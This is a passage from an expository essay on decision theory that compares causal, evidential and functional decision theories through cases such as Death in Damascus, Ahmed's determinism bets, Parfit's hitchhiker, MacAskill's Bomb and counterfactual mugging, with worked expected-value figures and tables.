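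An FDT agent can decide more easily because, in her graph, Death's location is downstream of her decision function, so he will be wherever she goes. She would die in either city, and fleeing would also cost her the $1,000 fare, so she stays.

Causal theorists reply that a CDT agent should not act on whatever credence she starts with. Levinstein and Soares report that Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) rely on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. An agent who starts 90% sure of staying calculates that fleeing is better. She considers herself rational, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She adjusts her credence and calculates again. If each round makes her more confident of the more attractive act without making her certain of it at once, she ends up at p = 0.5005, where she is indifferent and further calculation changes nothing.

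Joyce then permits her to do either. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe about her choice, and leaves open which acts are rational. Levinstein and Soares dislike Arntzenius's answer because they want a decision theory to guide action. They also let the agent decide by tossing a mental coin, which she will want to bias towards Damascus by 0.5005 to 0.4995. Death can predict this coin too, so she dies every time and pays for the flight almost half the time.

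At equilibrium she values each act as if it gave her an even chance of survival, although she is sure that she will die. The value of staying depends on 1 − p, her credence that she will flee, and the value of fleeing depends on p, her credence that she will stay. So each act gets its value entirely from cases in which she does the other. A causal theorist can reply that these values are only meant to compare her options, not to predict how she will fare. That reply is fair unless someone offers to sell her a real even chance of survival.

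### The random coin and Mount Olympus

Ahmed (2014) described that offer, in a case that Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers the agent an indeterministic coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it and flips it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival, and otherwise she dies.

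If a CDT agent values her life at $1,000, her expected values for staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. The coin costs $1, and its expected value is the average of the two minus that price, or $499. She therefore refuses the coin and dies. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse it in her place, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin.

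They mean their next case, Death on Olympus, to work against every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she escapes Death, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
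| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the climb pays less than going to the city where Death isn't. A CDT agent therefore rules out the climb, goes to one of the cities and gets nothing. FDT and EDT agents climb and get $500.

The case has less force against a convinced two-boxer than Levinstein and Soares suggest. She already rejects one-boxing because it is causally dominated, and climbing Olympus is causally dominated too. She will say that the climber, who met Death on the mountain, would have done better in either city. But in Newcomb's problem the CDT agent has a stable choice to defend, while here she can't settle on anything, because she would regret whichever option she became sure of. Levinstein and Soares rely on readers finding the right answers more obvious in these cases than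 in Newcomb's problem, where they admit that intuitions are divided.

They also discuss a case of Joyce's that is awkward for both sides. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 if she lacks the lesion and −30 if she has it, and not shooting is worth 0. If shooting is almost perfect evidence of the lesion, a CDT agent in equilibrium shoots about a quarter of the time and averages −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0.

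The FDT agent shoots too, at least on Levinstein and Soares's reading. A lesion can't alter what a fixed mathematical function returns, so they suppose that the lesion instead affects how often some other process controls the agent's hand. When the decision function has control, its output is no evidence about the lesion, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Levinstein and Soares concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they blame this on factors outside FDT's control. Causal theorists similarly say that two-boxers were unlucky in what the predictor had already done.

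Much therefore depends on which facts the theorist places downstream of the decision function. In Andy Egan's example, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she believes that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares treat being a psychopath as a matter of how one would choose in various circumstances. Their FDT agent reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she doesn't press it, even though people are born psychopaths or not and pressing it can't cause her to have been born one. They acknowledge that one could also model psychopathy, like the lesion, as something that bypasses her reasoning.

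### Betting on what settled the choice

Ahmed also has cases against causal decision theory that need no supernatural predictor, only an agent who believes in determinism. Kment restates one of them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either way you are betting on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with the actual laws of nature, necessitates that you keep your arm down.

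| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You are certain of determinism, and certain that you can't influence the past or the laws. If c is your credence in P, the causal calculation uses c for both acts:

EU(raise) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

EU(keep down) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead of keeping it down, whatever c is. But you know that P is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so everyone who raises an arm loses $1 and everyone who doesn't wins $1. Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not making that very bet, and he agrees with Ahmed that keeping your arm down is the only rational choice.

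The payoffs have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem, with the state of the universe yesterday replacing the predictor. Two of the two-boxer's usual defences are weaker here. She can no longer complain that somebody has set out to reward irrational people. She also can't hope for a mistake. In Newcomb's problem she might find the million in the box if the predictor was wrong, but nobody can win $10 in this bet, because nobody can raise an arm if the past and the laws necessitate keeping it down.

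### A broken law or a different past

The difficulty comes from a general fact about determinism. If the past and the laws together necessitate what I do, then in any possible situation where I do something else, either the past was different or something broke a law. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents this as a clash between four plausible claims about someone who chose option a:

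- If she hadn't chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
- If she hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If she hadn't chosen a, something that is in fact true would have been false.
- If two things would each have been the case, then whatever they jointly necessitate would have been the case too.

By the first two claims and the last, everything would have been just as it is, which contradicts the third.

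Lewis rejected the first claim. On his account, the nearest situation in which I act differently matches the actual past until shortly before the act. Then a small violation of the actual laws, which he called a miracle, leads to the different act, after which everything obeys the laws again. This keeps the past almost entirely fixed. But it means that if I had scratched my nose just now, the actual laws of physics would have been false.

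That can affect choices. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, retells Cian Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his life defending a deterministic system of laws that is in fact true. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity, but he is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account, if he gave the money, the laws would be false and his life's work would have been a mistake. He would hate that, so on this account he should keep his money. Dorr avoids this result by holding that the laws would still have been true and the past would have been very slightly different all the way back. Schwarz points out that the same problem then arises for someone who has devoted his life to a highly specific hypothesis about the past.

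Gallow adapts Ahmed's bets to show how both Lewis's and Dorr's positions can lead an agent to give up money. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 otherwise. You are sure that a will pay $10 and b will pay $1, so a seems the obvious choice. But if you take a, then by Lewis's standards taking b would have required a miracle, so b would have paid $11. If you take b and win $1, taking a would have required a miracle, so a would have paid nothing. Either way b looks better, so a CDT agent who uses Lewis's counterfactuals takes b and wins $1. If the bets are instead on exact initial conditions that you are certain of, the same argument leads a follower of Dorr to take b.

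Dorr's counterfactuals give the right answer in the arm case, because if the past varies with your act, so does P. Kment therefore constructs a parallel case in which the bet is about what the laws would necessitate given yesterday's actual state. Dorr's reading fails in this case, as Lewis's did in the original.

One could also reject the third claim and conclude that under determinism nothing depends on what anyone chooses. Gallow notes that a CDT agent would then assign all her options the same value in every decision.

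According to Kment, Joyce responds that a person whose act is already settled isn't facing a real decision, so she should compare her options assuming that determinism is false. In a version of the arm case where she isn't certain of determinism, this leads her to raise her arm. Kment answers with a choice between two bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly sure of determinism but follows Joyce's advice will ignore the case she thinks overwhelmingly likely and bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. I think this result is bad enough to reject the claim that she has no decision to make.

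### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow gives up the fourth claim, so that he can hold fixed both the laws and the past. He evaluates counterfactuals by intervening in causal models, much as Pearl does, and writes the influence of some variables on others as equations. For the bet on a miracle, let A be 1 if you take bet a and 0 if you take b, let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't, and let W be your winnings in dollars:

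W = 10 · A · (1 − M) + 11 · (1 − A) · M + (1 − A) · (1 − M)

You take bet a, no miracle happens, and you win $10. Your choice has no influence on M, so if A is changed to 0, M stays at 0 and W falls to 1, which means bet b would have paid $1. A CDT agent can therefore take bet a. A second model, which replaces M with a variable C for the initial conditions, gives the same result for the bet on the past.

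No correct model contains A, M and C together. Gallow requires that the variables in a model be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. But given the actual initial conditions and no miracle, you can only choose a. Gallow has independent reasons for the requirement. Without it, a model could treat "the die landed high" and "the die landed odd" as separate causes of a win on a 5, and we would have to accept that if the die hadn't landed high it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd it would still have landed high.

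As a result, Gallow's semantics doesn't settle what would have happened to the laws and the past together. He considers a bet on the conjunction "there are no miracles and the initial conditions are c", with the same payoffs as before. He doesn't know which option is right, but he denies that the case counts against CDT, because it is also unclear whether the conjunction is outside your control. Two things can each be outside your control even if their conjunction isn't. For example, if you don't toss a coin, you had no way to make it land heads and no way to make it land tails, but you could have made it land one or the other by tossing it.

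The coin shows that control doesn't always work as one might expect, but it doesn't make the bet hard, because you are certain of the conjunction and so expect $10 from a and $1 from b. Ahmed's arm case also remains a worry, because a causal theorist goes wrong there by holding the past fixed, and a semantics that lets her keep doing so offers no obvious help.

### Kment's hybrid

Kment changes the decision rule instead. He thinks you should hold fixed every fact that you take to be causally unaffected by your decision, including the past and the laws, and ask how each option would turn out given those facts. If they rule an option out, the question has no answer for that option. So he evaluates each option assuming that those facts allow it. In the arm case, if the past and the laws allow you to raise your arm, then P is false and raising it loses $1. If they allow you to keep it down, then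 P is true and keeping it down wins $1.

He proves that this rule mixes the two older theories:

U(A) = Cr(D ∣ ◇A) · EV(A ∣ D) + Cr(¬D ∣ ◇A) · CV(A ∣ ¬D)

Cr is your credence, D is the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A, and ◇A is the proposition that they leave A possible. EV is the value an EDT agent would give to A, and CV is the value a CDT agent would. Someone should reason like an EDT agent if she is sure that her act is already settled, and like a CDT agent if she is sure that it isn't.

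An agent faces a Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is sure that the past has settled her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000. If she is sure that the past has left it open, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. Kment says that if she is unsure, the answer depends on the details of her credences. If d is her credence that her choice is settled, one-boxing is better when 979,000d > 1,000(1 − d), or when d is more than about 0.001. An agent who follows Kment will therefore take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice is open.

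Critics object to a jump in these values. Suppose the agent becomes convinced that, given the past, her eventual choice had a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. As long as she is sure that both options remain possible, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. Once she is sure that the past determined her choice, one-boxing leads by $979,000. Kment replies that her relevant credences jump as well. If both options are possible, learning that one-boxing is possible gives her no evidence about the box. If the past determined her choice, one-boxing is possible only if she is going to do it, so learning that it is possible gives her excellent evidence that the box contains a million dollars. This explains the jump, but one can still doubt that the last hundredth of a per cent should matter so much.

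The rule can also require her to assert what she thinks is probably false. In one of Kment's examples, an agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L and wants to speak the truth. She has 60% credence that L is true and the past makes her deny it, 10% that L is true and the past makes her assert it, and 30% that L is false and her choice is a matter of chance. To evaluate asserting L, she sets aside the first possibility, which leaves a probability of 10/40, or a quarter, that L is true. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the second, which leaves a probability of 30/90, or a third, that L is false. So she should deny a theory that she thinks is 70% likely to be true, a result Kment finds plausible on reflection.

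Kment's one-boxer is also quite different from an FDT agent. She takes one box because physics has settled her choice, and it doesn't matter to her whether the predictor modelled her reasoning. If she is certain of determinism, she evaluates every option as an EDT agent would, so she will pay the XOR blackmailer from the previous section, whom both CDT and FDT agents refuse. Kment also doesn't claim to have solved Egan's button or Ahmed's coin.

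### How causal the counterfactuals are

These repairs all work on counterfactuals, so it is fair to ask what is still causal about the theory. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a decision theory based on counterfactuals is a rival to causal decision theory. Gallow replies that it is the most popular version of causal decision theory.

One of Kment's examples shows how the two ideas differ. If you or Mary presses a button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. Only the first press counts, and you know that Mary will press hers this evening whatever you do. If you press now, you cause the improvement, but the world would have improved anyway. An agent who wants her act to *cause* good outcomes should press, but one who cares only about how the world turns out has no reason to, which is also the result of the counterfactual calculation.

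The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel seems to have wanted a stricter theory, in which an outcome that isn't already the case counts in favour of an act only if the act would cause it. This would let Frank give to charity, since his gift would not cause the laws to be false. Schwarz argues that the theory fails in other cases. If Frank cares about speaking the truth, the theory gives that wish no weight, because saying something doesn't cause it to be true. And if the calculation leaves out whatever an act wouldn't cause, its probabilities may add up to less than one, which moves the value of the act towards zero.

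So a workable CDT needs counterfactuals that go beyond effects, and it remains causal because causal facts determine what those counterfactuals hold fixed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that FDT would be merely CDT with unusual counterfactuals if Yudkowsky and Soares meant only that a one-boxer would find a million in the box. But they also evaluate some acts by looking at situations in which the agent never performs them. For example, they judge refusing to pay a blackmailer by cases where nobody blackmails the agent.

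### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal counterfactual is defective for a deeper reason. A CDT agent imagines changing her act while everything upstream of it stays the same. If her decision function returns "stay", she has to imagine it still returning "stay" while her body leaves for Aleppo. They object that this is impossible for an agent whose acts simply are the outputs of that function.

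The charge fits a literal reading of the graphs, in which one cuts the arrows into the act and changes nothing else. Schwarz replies that in an ordinary causal hypothetical, the output of the decision function changes too. When we ask what would have happened if she had fled, we usually picture her deciding to flee, not her legs carrying her off against her will. Lewis's account allows for this, because his miracle happens shortly before the act and could be a slight change in her brain while she is still deliberating.

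Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the supposition still contains an impossibility, just in a different place. Death's prediction is held fixed, so if he made it by running the woman's decision function, the same function has now returned "stay" in his head and "flee" in hers. But the causal theorist can reply that after the change in the woman's brain, she no longer computes the function that Death ran. Which function she computes is a fact about one woman that could easily have been different. Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't make a similar supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which contradicts no mathematics.

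So the charge does not show that causal counterfactuals are incoherent. It is also risky for Yudkowsky and Soares to make, since an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. The causal theorist must accept that Death has made a mistake in the situation she imagines. This is possible if Death is merely very reliable. But if he can't err, or if the agent is betting on the past and is certain of determinism, she is choosing by how well she would do in a situation that she is sure will not happen.

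## Parfit's hitchhiker, the bomb and counterfactual mugging

Like the causal theorist who bets on the past, an FDT agent sometimes chooses on the basis of outcomes she is sure won't happen. She gives up money for the sake of those outcomes when she already knows what the predictor did and has seen evidence that rules them out. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to do this, though they disagree about Newcomb's problem when the box is closed.

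### A ride out of the desert

An agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Nobody can enforce the promise, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. She considers dying as bad as losing $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares take this problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit and ask whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

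Suppose the driver is equally good at recognising people who will pay and people who won't. Before the driver makes up her mind, the expected cost of each policy is:

Paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Paying is therefore the better policy by $979,010. But once the agent reaches the city, she has already had her ride, and refusing to pay leaves her $1,000 better off.

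The CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would gain her nothing more, and the EDT agent refuses because, given that she is in the city, paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves 99 out of 100 such agents behind.

The FDT agent pays the driver after reaching the city. Her model still includes the desert, where the driver's judgement depends on what her decision function returns for the input "I am in the city". When she imagines refusing to pay, she therefore imagines that the driver probably left her to die.

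The driver doesn't have to be very perceptive. If she is right with probability q, paying is the better policy when

q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000 < q × $1,000,000

which holds as soon as q is above about 0.50025.

Unlike the twin prisoner's dilemma, Parfit's hitchhiker can be solved without logical counterfactuals. The driver studies the agent, so an updateless CDT agent pays, just as she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the other CDT agents go wrong here, it is because once they are out of the desert, they no longer give any weight to the possibility of being left there.

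### The same problem with open boxes

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand in box A. The agent now sees both boxes full.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the million in place of the ride and the thousand in place of the fare. The expected payoffs support their argument if the predictor is 99% accurate and anyone who finds box B empty takes the thousand.

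| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, and gives up the thousand | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Trusted, and keeps the thousand | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Not trusted | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected value of a policy of giving it up | −$10,990 | $990,010 |
| Expected value of a policy of keeping it | −$990,000 | $11,000 |

Each figure on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one beside it. An agent who cares only about these amounts has no reason to treat the two cases differently. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000, while CDT and EDT agents take both boxes because they can see the million.

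Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the description of Newcomb's problem makes the money vivid, while the hitchhiker story makes death vivid and adds a moral reason not to cheat somebody who has saved your life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that presentation sways so easily. But the moral reason is more than presentation, because someone who wants to keep her word gains something by paying, even in the city. A CDT agent with that desire would pay too. Schwarz similarly suggests that the way to build an agent that cooperates with its twin or defies blackmailers is to change what it cares about and keep CDT.

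Yudkowsky and Soares also find it alarming that an EDT agent can expect to lose by learning more about her surroundings. She takes one box when she can't see into box B and both boxes when she can. A predictor who knows this will leave box B empty when it is transparent, so she would pay for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent never expects to lose by learning more, because she always acts as she would have committed herself to act.

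The predictor's exact rule matters. In Schwarz's version, a demon fills the box if she predicts that the participant will take only that box whatever the participant sees. Suppose the demon has erred and the box is empty. Schwarz says the natural answer to "what would you get if you took only this box?" is "an empty box", but he understands Yudkowsky and Soares to recommend taking only that box anyway. Under Drescher's rule, an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes the thousand, because the prediction was only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

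### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which the loss is much larger and in plain view. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will certainly burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your acts again.

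CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take Right. An FDT agent takes Left. If her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty. Let B be the amount in dollars at which she values not burning to death. In advance, the expected costs are:

Policy of taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × B

Policy of taking Right: about $100

Left is the better policy unless B is more than $10²⁶. If she values her life at a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average. But in the situation MacAskill describes, she is looking at the bomb and will die if she takes Left.

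He says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility, so she should never accept a certain loss when she could be certain of a smaller one. He considers the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that she is certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

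Several of MacAskill's readers pointed out that the hitchhiker who pays also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. She is safely in the city and can choose between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Anyone who thinks she should pay can't use the principle against the FDT agent in Bomb. MacAskill doesn't think she should pay. He would say that it is good to be the kind of person who pays, but that the act of paying is a mistake.

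One might still want to pay the driver and avoid the bomb, and the cases do differ in a way that could support this. People who would pay the driver reach the city 99% of the time, and their policy was meant to get them there, even though they then have to pay. People who would take Left see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, and their policy helps them by keeping them out of the situation in which MacAskill asks what they should do. This explains why Bomb feels so much worse, but it isn't obviously a reason to choose differently. If anything, the FDT agent's policy looks safer in Bomb, because it almost never harms her.

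The stakes also distort the comparison. A commenter under MacAskill's article points out that people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The FDT agent then pays $1,000 when she could pay $100, which is still odd, but no odder than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Her policy is the better one as long as the predictor errs less than one time in eleven, assuming it is equally reliable in both directions and anyone who sees an empty Left box takes it.

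Another difficulty is that nobody could be as sure of the description as MacAskill's figures require. Suppose you gave one chance in a million to the hypothesis that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb. If you knew that you were disposed to take Left, seeing the bomb would make you almost certain that the predictor was a fraud. An FDT agent doesn't rule out possibilities when she sees the bomb, but she does include the possibility of fraud when she calculates in advance which policy is best. A policy of taking Left now has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, so she would take Right if she valued her life at more than about $100 million. MacAskill can stipulate that there are no frauds, but then readers have to judge the case by imagining a degree of certainty they have never had.

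Wei Dai, in a comment on the same article, notes that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left, as anyone would. A real person who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and an updateless agent takes Right. The two sides disagree only if the simulation also sees a bomb. Some defenders of taking Left add that, in that version, you can't rule out being the simulation.

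### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz gives a less exotic case with the same structure. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer who predicts people's reactions extremely well offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1, and you know you will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom receive such a demand. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

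How reliable the blackmailer must be for an FDT agent to refuse depends on the amounts at stake. Suppose she demands $1, ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and she approaches only people she expects to pay. If she misjudges one person in a hundred, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs 99 cents, so an FDT agent pays. The agent refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times. FDT's refusal therefore depends on Schwarz's stipulation that the blackmailer is extremely reliable.

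In Schwarz's other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a good chance he would never have existed, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children.

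Suppose his existence is worth 100 to him and having children would take away 60. He is 90% sure that his father would have remained childless if FDT had recommended it. The FDT calculation gives 40 for having children and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for not having them, so he has children and ends up with 40. A CDT-following son of the same father would have stayed childless and kept 100.

This case is harder for FDT than blackmail is. The usual defence is that FDT agents do better because other people respond to what sort of agent they are. But the son's way of making decisions had no effect on his father, who chose before the son was born. An engineer designing the son to have the best possible life would make him a CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that we should compare families in which everybody follows the same theory. A family of CDT agents would have died out with the father. But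 that answer treats the theory as if it were chosen for the whole family at once, when the son can make only his own decision.

### Judging a choice by the prior

Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied to MacAskill that the theory does best when policies are judged by their expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem. As Bomb is described, an agent who would take Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of saving $100. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts a bet at such odds, loses, and then says that the bet looks irrational. But the gambler complains after her bet is over, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right.

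Demski answers that whoever describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge an agent by how she does across that whole process. Game theorists would draw the process as a tree with branches for chance events and choices. Demski's agent picks the plan with the highest average payoff over the whole tree. A CDT agent picks the plan that is best from each branching point onwards. If someone simply had to choose between burning and paying $100, with no predictor in the story, Demski would regard it as a different problem, and his agent would pay.

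MacAskill thinks that Demski's standard leads to absurd results. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and learned that you prefer hummus. Judged by your prior, it seems you should still order avocado. Demski replies that the standard applies to whole policies. The policy "order whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "order avocado whatever I learn", so his agent orders hummus. This answer succeeds for the same reason that Dai's updateless machine could learn from the balls it drew, which is that the outcome doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent would do if it had learned something different.

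It is harder to explain why one prior should count rather than another. MacAskill remarks that CDT and EDT could also do well on average over possible worlds if we can choose the worlds. In Bomb, Right is the better policy given the agent's probabilities just after she reads the note, while Left is better given her probabilities just before. We could also go back to a time when she had never heard of this predictor and thought she was just as likely to meet one who punishes people for taking Left. Demski's rule uses the probabilities in the problem's description, but a real agent isn't given such a description of her situation.

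MacAskill makes a related point about the test of asking which theory you would want your daughter to follow. Suppose long-dead predictors had filled the boxes she will face. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the boxes, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. Using the test therefore requires first deciding whose information matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

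### The critique restated in 2026

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, repeats MacAskill's case and adds one of his own. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If she predicts that you would, she wakes you; otherwise you stay asleep. Her predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you. An FDT agent who has been awake for thirty years cuts off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog calls this crazy, since the chance that the agent is awake is already 100%.

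This problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money. It is a better test because there is no driver to feel grateful to, so an agent who gives up the leg does so only for decision-theoretic reasons. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg has to say whether she pays out of honesty, because if she does, she agrees with the causal theorists.

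Like MacAskill and other causal theorists, Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes good dispositions from rational acts, and he accuses FDT's defenders of assuming that the two coincide. He thinks decision theory is only about the acts, and that how one should program an AI is a different question. He also rejects the claim that FDT agents get the most utility, because a predictor could give a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing.

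Yudkowsky and Soares's rough definition of fairness already excludes this predictor, which pays people for what they would do in a different problem from the one they face. The charge about dispositions is more serious. Some readers replied that "for no benefit" counts only future benefits. Two-boxers make the same assumption in Newcomb's problem, so an argument that relies on it can't persuade anyone who rejects it there. This shows that Bentham's Bulldog has not refuted FDT from neutral premises, but it makes the leg case no easier to accept. One commenter, who accepts the logical theories, admitted that Bomb is a hard case and said it is a mistake to claim that an FDT agent changes the past.

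*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, which appeared a few days later, suggests how to concede part of the charge. If agents pay the driver to cooperate with their past selves, causal theorists could keep their account of rational acts, and logical theorists could keep their advice. But an agent who wakes with both legs would still need a reason why she owes it to her past self to give one up.

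### Counterfactual mugging

In all these cases an FDT agent can say that her policy affects whether she ends up in the situation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes this feature. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Paying will have no other effect. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

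Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100.

| Case | What the agent sees | Chance of seeing it if she would bear the loss | Chance if she wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | the city | 99% | 1% |
| Bomb | a bomb in Left | 1 in a trillion trillion | nearly 100% |
| Counterfactual mugging | tails | 50% | 50% |

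In Parfit's hitchhiker, people who pay vastly outnumber those who don't among everyone who reaches the city. Payers in counterfactual mugging can't point to similar success among people in their position, because Omega asks payers and refusers equally often, and the refusers it asks all end up $100 richer than the payers. The payers who do well are those whose coins came up heads, and Omega doesn't ask them for money.

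According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse and UDT agents pay. The answer seems undefined for timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory, though he has argued for paying if the offer comes up repeatedly, since that improves the chance of winning in the next round. That reason would satisfy a CDT agent too, so the real test is a single offer. An agent who follows the FDT formula pays even then, because she never conditions on tails and so still counts the $10,000.

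A commenter on MacAskill's article who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the problem a more familiar form. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin at two to one. Nobody can enforce the bet, so whoever loses may back out, and the predictor will pay you only if it predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents for every dollar you stake. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you will back out whenever you lose, so the predictor will pay you nothing when you win.

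The argument for paying depends on giving heads and tails a probability of one half each, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where those probabilities come from. For someone who hears about the problem today, the coin could still land either way. But the agent in the story may learn of the coin and its result at the same time, so she may never have given heads an even chance. A defender of paying has to say that the probabilities of one half still count, because the agent would have assigned them if Omega had told her about the coin a little sooner.

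The dispute over priors also affects whether an updateless agent should pay Omega. A rival of Omega might give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average from meeting Omega, and a policy of refusing gains $10,000 from meeting the rival. Paying is better only if the agent was more than about twice as likely to meet Omega as the rival. An updateful agent can ignore the rival once she knows she has met Omega, but an updateless agent needs to know how common such predictors are among all the ones she might have met.

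Some defenders of paying try to avoid averaging by making the game symmetrical. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Payers end up with $9,900 and refusers with nothing, however the coin lands. But an agent might pay in this game only because she can infer from her own choice what she would have done in the other case. She could still refuse in Nesov's original game, where she never receives what she would have won had the coin landed the other way.

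### Caring about one's own branch

The agent's values matter as well as her probabilities. Before the toss, even a selfish agent wants a policy of paying, since she may be the one who gets the $10,000. After tails, only the person she would have been after heads could have enjoyed the money. If she cares only about how things go for herself in the actual world, she has no reason to spend $100 on that person.

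Dai raised this difficulty when he commented on Bomb. In UDT, the agent's utility function is defined over histories of the world, with no marker showing which person in the history she is. This forces her to be altruistic towards her copies. An agent with indexical selfishness, who cares about whoever is at the marker, can't express her values this way. Dai thinks humans plausibly have such values, so an updateless theory may not suit them. He doesn't think it makes sense to build indexically selfish values into an AI, and he is satisfied with UDT as an account of how an AI should ideally choose.

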